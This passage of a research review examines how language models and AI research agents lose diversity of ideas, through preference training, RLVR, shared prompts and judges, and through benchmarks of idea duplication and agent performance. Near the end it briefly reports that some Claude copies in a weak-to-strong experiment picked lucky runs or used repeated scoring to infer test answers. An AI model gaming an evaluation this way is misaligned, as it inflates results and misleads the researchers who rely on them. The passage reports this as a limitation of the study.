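This is solid evidence that raters favor typical text. Equally correct answers may still differ in clarity or completeness, though, so a typical answer may deserve its higher rating. The size of the effect on a trained model is less certain. The test measures typicality per token, whereas the derivation uses the probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 cannot go directly into the formula for γ. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once on the original ratings and once on ratings corrected for typicality.

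Typicality bias also cannot be the whole explanation, because Think lost most of its diversity before its own preference training began. Its two teachers may, however, have passed on some loss of diversity from their preference training. Collecting more ratings would not help if raters share the bias, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that the effect persists as preference datasets grow.

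### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

In mathematics and programming, a computer can check answers without human raters. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. Suppose the model finds the answer nine times by a common method and once by a rare one. Training then reinforces the common method nine times as often, so the rare method's share can shrink even though it works.

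Researchers measure the consequences with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

Suppose a model solves one problem 30 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time, and training changes these rates to 90 and 0 percent. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

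In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models they were trained from caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percent at 128 attempts. During one training run, success in one attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while success within 256 attempts fell.

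With many attempts, a model could also guess some answers correctly. But Yue and colleagues read the models' solutions to the hardest problems they had solved in a school arithmetic set, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the starting model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. They concluded that this kind of training makes existing solutions easier to find but does not teach new reasoning.

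Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the decline but dispute the conclusion. Training usually makes about eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is one in eight, and 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. Further training on that problem can therefore barely improve pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often.

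They tested this explanation by training a 7-billion-weight mathematics model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. With no correct attempts to reward, training could only make the failed ones less likely. Even so, pass@256 rose above the starting model's level on difficult tests. Ordinary training also made some problems solvable that the starting model had failed 256 times, but a larger number stopped being solvable.

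The same team then built a method that skips problems where further practice would do little to improve the chance of success over many attempts. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in 256 attempts.

| Test | Before training | Standard training | Skipping solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
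| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

The new method avoided the decline on all four tests and also improved the success rate on a single attempt. The only large gain over the starting model was on AIME 2025, where it solved three more of the 30 problems. All the results come from one training set and models of one size.

Two other papers from 2026 try to identify when the decline occurs. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), training helps when the model's most common answer is correct and does harm when the correct answer appears but is not the most common. Earlier, Liu and colleagues had argued that longer training keeps the trained model ahead even at large *k*. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theorem that would reconcile this with the findings of Yue and colleagues. Under its assumptions, the starting model overtakes the trained one if and only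 if training reduces success across a dense range of hard problems.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that sharpening can also create new abilities, because practice on solvable problems makes the individual steps of long solutions more reliable. A ten-step solution succeeds only about 0.1 percent of the time if each step succeeds half the time, but about 35 percent of the time if each step succeeds 90 percent of the time.

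Reinforcement learning can make a model's outputs less diverse, but how much depends on the problems and the training procedure. RL-Zero kept 93 percent of its diversity overall, while the reinforcement-learning stage of Instruct removed 37 percent of the base model's diversity on school arithmetic. Most of this evidence comes from small open models, and pass@k counts solved problems, not different methods. Few research ideas can be checked automatically, so the results probably apply best to agents trying to raise a measurable score, such as the training speed of a small model.

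### The same prompt and papers

The probability of an idea also depends on the instructions and papers in front of the model. If a laboratory gives its copies different starting material, the total entropy of their ideas has two parts:

$$H(X) = H(X \mid C) + I(X;C)$$

Here *X* is the idea, *C* is the starting material, $H(X \mid C)$ is the average entropy among copies with the same material, and $I(X;C)$ is the information, in bits, that the material gives about the idea. Suppose each of four sets of papers leads to three equally popular directions. If no two sets share a direction, the team covers 12. If all four sets lead to the same three directions, the team covers only three, the same number as with one set.

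Tang and Yang started each idea-generation run with five related papers, and all but the simplest set-up could search for more. Every prompt asked for something novel. The resulting ideas were still closer to the starting papers, at an average distance of 0.322, than later human papers that cited at least one of those papers, at 0.410. Of the five models, GPT-5.4 stayed closest, at 0.289.

The gap is consistent across all 12 fields of science, so the ideas clearly stay near their starting papers. It is weaker evidence that the papers make copies overlap, because human authors had read much more than five papers and had months to develop their ideas. Researchers could isolate the effect by giving one group of copies identical papers, another group different papers and a third none, while keeping the question and model the same. The spread between different models in the study, 0.570, was only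 slightly above the overall 0.554, which could reflect the shared papers or similar training. The same uncertainty applies to the Claude research agents that converged on the dominant literature, which a later section covers.

Even the layout of a prompt may matter. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Yun and colleagues found in 2025 that chat templates, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, reduce diversity.

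### Choosing with the same judge

Most research agents generate several ideas and develop only the one that looks best. If all copies rank ideas alike, choosing this way can remove much of the variety in the ideas they generated.

Suppose each copy drafts 20 ideas at random from the even list of 200 and submits the one it ranks highest. With identical rankings, 88 percent of submissions come from the top 20 ideas, and two copies submit the same idea about once in 20 tries, compared with once in 200 without selection. For *T* equally likely ideas and *m* drafts per copy, the average number of tries until two submissions match is approximately

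$$\frac{T(2m-1)}{m^2} \approx \frac{2T}{m}$$

The approximation on the right holds when *m* is large. If every copy instead had its own unrelated ranking, the submissions would stay evenly spread over all 200 ideas.

This narrowing is useful if the top-ranked ideas are the best, but model judges have had trouble recognizing good research ideas, as the human comparisons by Si and colleagues showed. They may also prefer typical ideas. In one dataset that *Verbalized Sampling* examines, GPT-4 had picked the answer it judged better in each pair. Five base models assigned a higher probability to GPT-4's choice than to the other answer 57.5 to 60.2 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no relation. The comparison did not hold quality constant, so the result is only weak evidence of a bias toward typical answers.

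Voting among answers from one model can select a mistake that many of the answers share. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues found that taking the most frequent of 16 answers was less accurate than taking a single answer, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

There is little evidence on whether ranking narrows the range of research ideas. In Tang and Yang's study, Co-Scientist, in which agents rank competing hypotheses in a tournament, produced a slightly wider spread than a single plain request (0.563 against 0.546). But Co-Scientist also rewarded novelty and searched the literature, and either could have offset a narrowing from the ranking. A clean experiment would keep the drafts fixed and change only the judge, comparing one model's choices with those of several models, human experts and a random draw.

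### What more sampling can offset

More draws can make up for unevenness from pretraining as long as the rarer ideas keep a reasonable probability. An idea with a 1 in 950 chance per draw needs about 660 draws for an even chance of appearing. After the sharpening in the example with γ = 2, it needs about 40,000. More sampling still works in principle, but few laboratories would pay for that many research proposals.

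Raising the temperature may not bring back a solution that reinforcement learning has made rare. Yue and colleagues raised it until the trained model's answers were as unpredictable, token by token, as the starting model's, but the trained model still solved fewer problems over many attempts than the starting model did.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how a model is used cannot restore its lost diversity. In their main test, they switched off Think's written reasoning, and its answers stayed just as similar. A different prompt might do better. Zhang and colleagues propose one that, in their own tests, recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity, as a later section discusses.

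Adding copies does little to offset the effect of a shared prompt, because each new copy reads the same material. If a copy has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an idea after reading those five papers but a one-in-a-hundred chance after reading five others, replacing the papers helps far more than adding copies. More drafts also won't get an idea submitted if the judge always ranks it below the others. They can even increase the overlap. If each copy in the earlier example drafts 100 ideas instead of 20 before choosing, two copies submit the same idea about a quarter of the time.

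## Measured duplication in generated research ideas

By one count, 95 percent of the research ideas a model writes on a topic repeat earlier ones. By another measure, generated ideas are only 7.5 percent less spread out than human papers. The two results are compatible because the researchers gave their models different starting material and measured overlap differently.

### Four thousand ideas on one topic

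The 95 percent figure comes from a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. All seven topics concerned new ways of prompting language models, for example to reduce bias or to write better code. On each topic the model wrote 4,000 short proposals under the same headings, from the problem to the experiment plan. To encourage variety, the researchers added ten randomly chosen papers to half of the prompts.

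Only about 200 ideas per topic counted as distinct at the 0.8 similarity threshold. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch, and the running total of distinct ideas levelled off.

Unlike isolated copies, the model could see the titles of its earlier ideas. Seeing them may have prevented some repeats, but it may also have kept the model on familiar themes. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) argues that a model's early ideas constrain its later ones.

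The experts who reviewed ideas for Si and colleagues rated the model's ideas as more novel than the human ones, at 5.64 against 4.84 on a ten-point scale. The model could score higher and still repeat itself because the reviewers judged each idea by itself, and the 5.64 is the average for the 49 ideas that the system ranked highest after removing duplicates. For example, the model wrote at least two proposals to treat several possible answers as a "quantum superposition", and either may look original to someone who reads only that one. The human ideas were also not the experts' best. Of the 49 participants, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it at about the top 43 percent of their own past ideas.

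### Ideas from many sets of papers

Tang and Yang gave their models much more varied starting material. They used 11,520 sets of five related papers in 155 research areas, such as pancreatic cancer treatment and offshore wind power. They combined five scaffolds with five models, and each combination produced at most one idea per set, for a total of 219,655 ideas. They measured breadth as the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between ideas in the same research area. This was 0.554 for the generated ideas, 7.5 percent lower than the 0.599 for the human papers used as starting material. The gap was similar when they measured each idea's distance from the average position of its area (0.340 against 0.362).

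Generated ideas were narrower in 11 of the 12 fields. In mathematics they were broader by 0.008, which was not significant at the 1 percent level. The 12 gaps average about 0.030, with or without weighting by the number of research areas, while the overall gap is 0.045. The difference in breadth may therefore be closer to 5 percent than to 7.5 percent, depending on how one groups the ideas.

The ideas stayed closer to their starting papers than later human work did, and they differed from those papers mostly in method. About 90 percent of the ideas used a method absent from the starting papers, but only 10.5 percent asked a new research question. It is hard to tell how unusual this is without comparable figures for human papers.

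In one example from the study, the model Gemma-4-31B-IT was given five papers on learning from graphs, which are networks of linked items, and wrote a proposal in each of the five scaffolds. Four of the five proposals used random walks through the graph, and four used polynomial functions. Both came from the starting papers.

GPT-5.4 had the widest gap of any model, with a breadth of 0.518 against 0.585 for the matching human papers. It was the only commercial model of the five and probably the most capable. To save money, Tang and Yang ran it only on papers from 2022, in 2,400 of their 232,800 runs, so this result rests on less data than the others. GPT-5.4 was also the only model whose ideas fell in research areas about as well cited as those of later human papers. Its ideas apparently came from a narrow range of well-regarded topics. But citations of neighboring papers are a weak guide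 to an idea's value. Among human papers, their correlation with a paper's own citations was only 0.155.

Ideas from different models were 0.570 apart on average, compared with 0.599 for human ideas. Mixing models might therefore close roughly 29 to 41 percent of the gap in breadth between a single model and humans. The lower figure uses the single-model average for the four models that ran on every set of papers (0.558), and the higher one uses the average for all five (0.550). Qwen3-35B-A3B reached 0.572 by itself, so ideas from different models were, on average, no further apart than those of the most varied single model. Changing the scaffold had about the same effect as changing the model, with an average distance of 0.572. A weak model can also increase the distance by producing confused proposals that aren't worth testing.

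Each combination of scaffold and model ran only once per set of papers, so the study never compares two copies of one model given the same instructions and papers. Such copies would probably overlap more than these figures indicate.

### What kinds of ideas models prefer

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) sorted ideas by the reason for doing the study and by the type of method, because distances between ideas do not show what the ideas have in common. Each idea gets one main label from each column below, in any combination.

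| Reason for the study | Type of method |
|---|---|
| A contradiction or surprising failure | Combine or unify separate work |
| A missing explanation | Extend a method to new conditions |
| Assumptions that are too narrow | Make a method more robust |
| Missing evidence or measurements | Derive a theory or formal model |
| Separate lines of work to connect | Measure something systematically |
| A risk of failure, bias or harm | Build a tool, material or system |
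| A shortage of money, data or time | Optimize or search |

The researchers began with 11,683 published papers, about half from machine learning conferences and half from the journal *Nature Communications*. A language model extracted the main idea of each paper and picked out around six earlier works that had probably led to it. Nine models then each wrote one idea based on the titles and abstracts of those earlier works. GPT-5.4-mini labelled both the human and the generated ideas.

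Chen and colleagues report entropy as a fraction *h* of its maximum. The second and third columns below show the effective number of categories, which is $7^h$ when there are seven categories. The last two columns show the share of bridge ideas, which are meant to connect separate lines of work.

| Source | Effective reasons (of 7) | Effective methods (of 7) | Bridge ideas, machine learning | Bridge ideas, *Nature Communications* |
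|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 6.1 | 6.0 | 14% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4 | 5.5 | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 59% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.6 | 4.2 | 74% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.5 | 5.0 | 72% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.0 | 4.9 | 72% | 54% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.9 | 4.2 | 82% | 45% |

Across both groups of papers, bridge ideas made up 12.1 percent of the human ideas and 47.1 to 64.2 percent of the generated ones, depending on the model. Methods that mainly combine existing work accounted for 5.1 percent of human ideas and 22.5 to 38.7 percent of generated ones. In a closer look at two models, the researchers reduced each idea to one sentence. "Integrate" was the main verb in 34 percent of the generated ideas and 2 percent of the human ones. Human researchers more often proposed replacing one part of a method or separating two effects that earlier work had confused.

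The prompt may have caused some of this. It described the model as skilled at synthesizing the literature and asked for one coherent idea based on several papers, which encourages combining them. With more neutral wording, the share of bridge ideas fell from 50 to 45 percent for Qwen3-8B and rose from 52 to 55 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But the neutral prompt still asked for one idea from a handful of papers. The human authors had read far more and had no such instruction, so part of the gap probably comes from the task.

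The labels are another possible weakness. Two of the researchers checked 150 of them and agreed closely with GPT-5.4-mini, but they saw its labels before giving their own, which tends to raise agreement.

The models' ideas became less varied when they had more information or reasoned for longer. In a sample of 1,000 ideas, Qwen3-8B proposed 456 bridge ideas when it worked from abstracts and 551 when it worked from summaries of the full papers. With its thinking mode on, it proposed bridge ideas 71 percent of the time, and its effective number of reasons fell from 3.6 to 2.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed in the same direction in both tests, but by less.

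Poor ideas do not fully explain the narrow range. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how precisely an idea identifies a problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.60 and the human papers 2.56. Its ideas were also slightly less generic. In machine learning, however, well over a third of its ideas would need a different reason for its distribution of reasons to match the human one.

### Counting repeats and averaging distances

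A simple example shows how the 95 percent and the 7.5 percent can both be true. Suppose a model draws evenly from a list of 200 ideas, and any two different ideas on the list are 0.599 apart, the same distance as between the human papers in Tang and Yang's study.

| Ideas generated | Share that repeat an earlier idea | Average distance between two ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 0.596 |
| 100 | 21% | 0.596 |
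| 400 | 57% | 0.596 |
| 4,000 | 95% | 0.596 |

An idea counts as a duplicate if it matches any earlier idea, so the duplicate rate rises as the model writes more ideas. The average distance between ideas depends only on how often two random ideas match, which here is one pair in 200 no matter how many ideas the model writes. The duplicate rate can therefore reach 95 percent while the average distance is only half a percent below the average for human ideas.

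By this standard, a difference of 7.5 percent is large. If exact repeats alone caused it, about one pair in 13 would have to be identical. The generated ideas started from thousands of different sets of papers, so it is more likely that they are all slightly more similar to one another.

Essays show a similar effect of scale. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), Moon and colleagues found that each additional AI-generated essay contributed fewer new ideas than each additional human-written one, and that the difference grew with the number of essays.

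The studies also used different starting material. Si and colleagues requested 4,000 ideas on one narrow topic, while Tang and Yang had around 1,400 ideas per research area from about 74 sets of papers. Results from Chen and colleagues, who used the same embedding model as Tang and Yang, hint at how much this matters. When Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked from the same earlier papers, their ideas were only 0.17 apart on average, compared with 0.570 between different models in Tang and Yang's data. The human idea was further away, at 0.28 from Qwen3-8B's and 0.22 from DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. The two studies embedded texts in different formats, so the distances are not strictly comparable, but much of the breadth that Tang and Yang measured probably came from the variety of papers they supplied.

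### Shared wording

Models write in a more uniform style than people, and embedding similarity can reflect similar wording rather than similar ideas. Deng and colleagues found examples in their study of fitness products. Two people used different words to suggest eating more fruit, and their answers had a similarity of only 0.37. A model's proposals for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. Errors like these make people's ideas look more varied than they are and models' ideas look less varied than they are.

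Kumar, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?*, tested how well software can recognize matching research ideas, using 61 pairs that expressed the same idea and 61 that did not. BERTScore, a measure based on embeddings, was right 75.4 percent of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right 91.8 percent of the time with the best prompt they tried. However, they calculated their own index of idea diversity by averaging distances between embeddings, much as Tang and Yang did later.

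The count by Si and colleagues is vulnerable to this problem because all 4,000 proposals followed one template and described similar background. Tang and Yang reduced it by having Gemma-4-31B-IT summarize every idea and every human paper under the same headings. They then embedded only the research question and the method. Using the same summarizer for both removes most differences in style, but the gap between the generated ideas and the human papers remained.

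Two other results do not depend on embeddings. Chen and colleagues compared ideas by category and found a wide gap between people and models. Deng and colleagues sorted product ideas by meaning and still found less variety in the output of plainly prompted models. So shared wording probably exaggerates the gap rather than creating it. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found AI-generated ideas less diverse in all five of its datasets of product and other non-research ideas, but it relied on cosine similarity, so shared wording could have exaggerated that result too.

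### The choice of threshold

Si and colleagues published three sample ideas, each with the most similar idea they could find. The two proposals with a similarity of 0.81 both split a question into ever smaller parts, ask for the model's confidence in each part and combine the results, so calling them duplicates seems fair. The two "quantum superposition" proposals, at 0.77, fall below the threshold of 0.8 and count as distinct, even though they share a metaphor and much of their method. The proposals in the pair at 0.70 do use different methods. The threshold looks reasonable and perhaps a little lenient, but three pairs are far too few to estimate how often it misclassifies a pair.

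Even a tiny error rate can greatly inflate the measured duplicate rate when each idea is compared with thousands of others. Suppose all 4,000 ideas were different, but the embedding wrongly matched one random pair in 1,000. If the errors were independent, the last idea would have a 98 percent chance of at least one false match. Only about 980 ideas would count as distinct, so the measured duplicate rate would be 75 percent.

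Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and the threshold misses some true repeats, so nobody can tell from this example whether 200 is too low. Human judgments of a random sample of pairs, and counts at several thresholds, would resolve most of this uncertainty.

### Comparing one model with many authors

Si and colleagues had no human comparison for their duplicate rate, and people repeat each other too. In Kornish and Ulrich's study, students' ideas for classroom technology implied a pool of about 1,100 distinct ideas. Drawing 4,000 ideas from a pool that size would produce about 1,070 distinct ones, a duplicate rate of 73 percent. The comparison is loose because product ideas are not research ideas and human raters decided which ones matched. But it suggests that a large group of people working on one topic would also produce many repeats.

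The human papers in Tang and Yang's study came from thousands of authors. Deng and colleagues argue that each person knows a small and different part of what humanity knows, whereas every session of a model draws on the same combined knowledge. Pooling many authors therefore adds variety that no single author has. Comparing a model with many authors is right for a laboratory that wants copies to do the work of a research community, because the laboratory could lose that variety. The comparison is not a fair test of whether a model has a narrower range of ideas than one scientist, which would require long lists of ideas from individual scientists.

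Published papers also differ from each other partly because scientists avoid projects that others have finished, and journals reject papers that repeat earlier work. The generated ideas did not go through these filters. Comparing them with early project plans or grant applications would be fairer and would probably show a smaller gap.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated any of these three studies of research ideas with late-2026 models. The closest replication is by Deng and colleagues, whose work concerns fitness products. They ran their experiments on GPT-4o, then repeated them on GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro to check that the conclusions held. A later section covers the prompts they tested.

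Existing studies give little reason to expect more capable models to overlap less. GPT-5.4 had the narrowest range of the models Tang and Yang tested. In Chen and colleagues' data, GPT-OSS-120B used fewer effective reasons than the smaller GPT-OSS-20B (2.9 against 3.2), and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used fewer than DeepSeek-V4-Flash (3.5 against 3.8). But Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the broadest range of the nine models, so differences in training may matter more than size. None of these models ran experiments on its ideas, and agents that do may change direction when they see the results.

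## Whether more varied ideas improve research results

Agents that run experiments also tend to produce similar ideas. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents worked on five machine-learning research tasks. They gave their methods different names, but the methods for each task were mostly small variations on one approach. All four methods for continual learning (learning new tasks without forgetting old ones) added small trainable modules to the model and penalized changes to important weights. The prompt strongly encouraged the agents to propose many ideas or look for inspiration in the literature, but they rarely did.

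Converging can be sensible once agents have results to guide them. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) follows agents through 10,000 experiments. The entropy of the configurations they tried fell from about 2.8 to 0.8 as they settled on the pretrained video model that led the leaderboard. Entropy then rose to about 3.8 when instructions in their prompts forced them to explore again. A narrow search can therefore mean that the agents have found something good, or that they never looked elsewhere. Researchers have to compare the results of narrower and broader searches to find out whether overlap does harm.

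### Varied drafts and Kaggle medals

The largest comparison uses MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model for a dataset. An agent earns a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the human competitors. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (2025), Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues ran six language models in two scaffolds and repeated each combination 10 to 20 times, for a total of 11,000 runs and 264,000 GPU-hours.

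Each agent began by drafting up to five solutions. The researchers, most of them at Meta, recorded which type of model each draft planned to train, such as a convolutional network or a set of decision trees. For each pass through the 75 competitions, they calculated the Shannon entropy of these choices and the medal rate. The correlation between entropy and medal rate was 0.57, so differences in entropy account for about a third of the variation in medal rates. The correlation between entropy and average score was 0.72.

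Ability may explain part of this correlation, because the language models form two clusters. The agents running o3, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b won more medals and averaged 3.5 different architectures in their first five drafts. Those running Llama Maverick, Devstral and CWM won fewer medals and averaged 2.8. The stronger models may be better at everything, including thinking of alternatives. If membership in the stronger cluster had a correlation of 0.75 with both entropy and medal rate, the overall correlation would be 0.56 even if variety made no difference within either cluster. The roughly 147 passes through the benchmark also come from only six language models, so they are much weaker evidence than passes by 147 unrelated agents would be.

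The entropy measure also mixes drafts from different competitions. It must do so because five drafts can contain at most 2.3 bits of entropy, and the reported values run from about 2.5 to 4.5. An agent could therefore write five identical drafts for every competition and still have fairly high entropy because it skillfully chose decision trees for tables and convolutional networks for images. Counting the different architectures within each competition avoids this problem, and Audran-Reiss and colleagues found that this count also rises with the medal rate. But the models still form the same two clusters on this count.

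The scaffold affects variety too. Two architectures accounted for 70 percent of o3's first drafts in a scaffold called AIDE, while the four most common accounted for 68 percent in another, AIRA-Greedy.

### Asking for similar ideas

Audran-Reiss and colleagues tested for cause and effect by changing the instructions while keeping the model the same. They ran DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, on 22 of the competitions, with ten repeats and two search procedures. Greedy search keeps building on the best solution so far, while Monte Carlo tree search sometimes returns to less successful ones.

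The normal agents had three features that encouraged variety. They could see descriptions of their earlier drafts, their prompt asked for a different approach each time, and it specified a simple first draft, two moderately complex ones and two advanced ones. For comparison, the researchers removed the request for variety and the levels of complexity, and told the agents to propose ideas similar to their earlier drafts. The share of competitions in which an agent's drafts used at most two architectures rose from 40 to 70 percent.

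| Measure | Greedy, normal | Greedy, similar ideas | Tree search, normal | Tree search, similar ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medal rate | 45.5% | 38.6% | 47.0% | 38.6% |
| Valid submissions | 98% | 92% | 98% | 90% |
| Average score | 89 | 83 | 91 | 82 |

The average score runs from 0 for the worst human result to 100 for the best. The medal rate fell by 6.9 percentage points with greedy search and 8.4 with tree search, which is about 15 and 18 fewer medals in 220 attempts.

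About half of this decline came from two competitions on converting written text, such as dates and numbers, into the words a speaker would use. Agents told to repeat themselves kept trying T5, an older language model, and running out of time. Normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other drafts to fall back on. If failed submissions count as zero, they account for nearly the whole drop in average score. Among valid submissions, the average would have fallen only from 91 to 90 with greedy search and from 93 to 91 with tree search.

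Variety therefore helped largely because the agent had different solutions to try when it could not get one running. Newer models write better code and probably need this help less. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect variety to remain useful because it lets agents explore more of the possible solutions, but they note that coding failures made this benefit hard to measure.

The new instructions may also have hurt performance in ways unrelated to variety. An agent that has to imitate its earlier drafts cannot switch to something it expects to work better, and the researchers also removed the request for more advanced drafts. In a separate test with greedy search, they removed all three features that encourage variety but did not ask for similar ideas. The medal rate was 44 to 46 percent at every temperature from 0.05 to 2, about the same as for the normal agent. These results cover only performance,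 so it is unclear how much narrower the drafts became, but they suggest the explicit instruction to repeat ideas caused most of the damage. None of the tests made the agents more varied than normal, which is the change a laboratory would want to make.

Later work often cites the study more simply. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), for example, cites it for the claim that the diversity of an agent's ideas predicts its performance on MLE-bench. The two are correlated, but this doesn't establish whether making an agent's ideas more varied would improve its results. The same paper introduces an agent that proposes research ideas for another agent to carry out. Its ideas were not significantly more novel in method than those of an agent by Si and colleagues, but they were more feasible and won more of the head-to-head comparisons after the experiments were run. This suggests that the ability to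 carry out an idea matters a great deal.

### Changing the agent or the model

One way to separate the effect of variety from that of ability is to compare different agents that run the same language model. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) did this on eight research problems, including learning from few examples, protecting private training data and reducing unfair predictions. Each agent started from working code for an established method and had 100 steps to improve it. The researchers repeated this three times and kept the best result.

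They measured variety in the code instead of the stated ideas. An embedding model turned the program at each step into a vector $e_t$, and the diversity of a run with *n* valid programs was their average distance from the mean vector $\bar{e}$:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \lVert e_t - \bar{e} \rVert$$

The AI Scientist tests many ideas side by side, AIDE searches a tree of solutions, and in this study Claude Code refined one solution step by step. The table shows how many of the eight problems each set-up had the best result on. One problem was a tie.

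| Agent and model | Diversity | Best results | Steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, GPT-5 | 28.5 | 1 | 100% |
| AI Scientist, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.9 | 4 | 100% |
| AIDE, GPT-5 | 28.6 | 1 | 54% |
| AIDE, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.4 | 2 | 69% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.1 | 8.8 | 1 | 7% |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the AI Scientist wrote more varied code than AIDE and had more of the best results. With GPT-5, the two agents were almost equally varied and had one best result each. Zou and colleagues conclude that variety tends to go with better results when the language model stays the same. The pattern disappears when the agent stays the same and the model changes. Both agents wrote more varied code with GPT-5 than with Gemini 2.5 Pro but had fewer of the best results. Differences in the models' reasoning and coding ability could easily outweigh the effect of variety.

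The evidence for the same-model pattern is weak because it comes from only two pairs of agents, and one pair was nearly tied on diversity. The gap in the other pair, 20.9 against 18.4, is small compared with the variation within each set-up. AIDE also completed only 54 to 69 percent of its steps, partly because its cloud service sometimes failed, and it could edit only one file at a time. Either problem could have hurt its results even if its ideas were just as varied.

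Diversity correlated positively with performance on five of the eight problems, including 0.84 on continual learning and 0.63 on learning from few examples. The correlation was slightly negative on causal inference and privacy. Each correlation appears to use only 15 runs, three for each set-up, so Claude Code has a large influence on it. Claude Code had by far the lowest diversity, but it stopped after about seven steps, which would limit both its variety and its results.

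The Kaggle experiments and FML-bench measured how varied one agent's successive attempts were. Two studies from Anthropic tested what happens when several copies work at once and can see each other's results.

### Nine copies with assigned directions

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment in which teams of Claude Opus 4.6 copies worked on weak-to-strong supervision. In this problem, a strong model has to learn a task from a weaker model's labels, which are often wrong. People would face a similar problem if they had to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the experiment, a model with 4 billion weights learned from one with 0.5 billion to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

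The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR). If the weak teacher has accuracy *w*, the strong model trained on correct labels has accuracy *c*, and the strong model trained with the agents' method has accuracy *s*, then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - w}{c - w}$$

A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the strong model could reach 80 percent with correct labels. A PGR of 0.23 would then mean 64.6 percent accuracy, and 0.97 would mean 79.4 percent.

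Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. A team of nine Claude copies reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison is not equal, because the human figure is a baseline from existing methods and the copies worked for 800 hours in total.

Each copy in that team started with a different, deliberately vague research direction and worked out the specific ideas itself. A second team of nine had no assigned directions. The copies in both teams ran their own experiments but shared findings and code through a forum.

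Another Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven method families, such as self-training, data filtering and combining several models. The team without directions soon concentrated on a few families, especially self-training, while the team with directions kept its ideas spread across more of them. The team with directions also improved faster and finished with a higher score. According to Anthropic's summary, the team without directions scored almost triple the human baseline, which would be a PGR of a little under 0.69.

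This comparison is the most direct evidence that overlap among parallel copies slows research, but it included only one team of each kind. Wen and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the entropy by resampling individual copies, so the intervals reflect differences between copies in the same team, not how much the result would change with a new team. Since the copies read each other's findings, one lucky discovery can improve the whole team's results.

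How specific the directions are may also matter. During development, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance for the copies to carry out, and progress was much worse. The pool leaned heavily toward a few directions, such as self-training, and many ideas that sounded reasonable did not work. With a vague direction, a copy could drop a failing idea early and try a similar one.

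They also tried an evolutionary search, which modifies earlier ideas according to their scores and can force a team to keep exploring neglected directions. Letting the copies choose their next idea worked better. The search uses only the score, so it may abandon a good direction after one bad result, whereas a copy can read the training logs, find a faulty setting and run the experiment again.

The high score did not carry over to a commercial model. The researchers applied one of the team's best methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the range of random variation. They suspect that the signal they extracted from the larger model was too weak, and they tried only one way of extracting it. In other tests, the team's best method worked on both mathematics and programming data, and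 another method worked on mathematics but not programming.

The copies could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some picked lucky runs or used the scores to work out individual test answers, which may have inflated both teams' scores. Nobody has tested whether methods from the team with assigned directions transfer better to other tasks than methods from the team without them, so the benefit of assigning directions is known only for the original task.

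### Five copies on ten alignment failures

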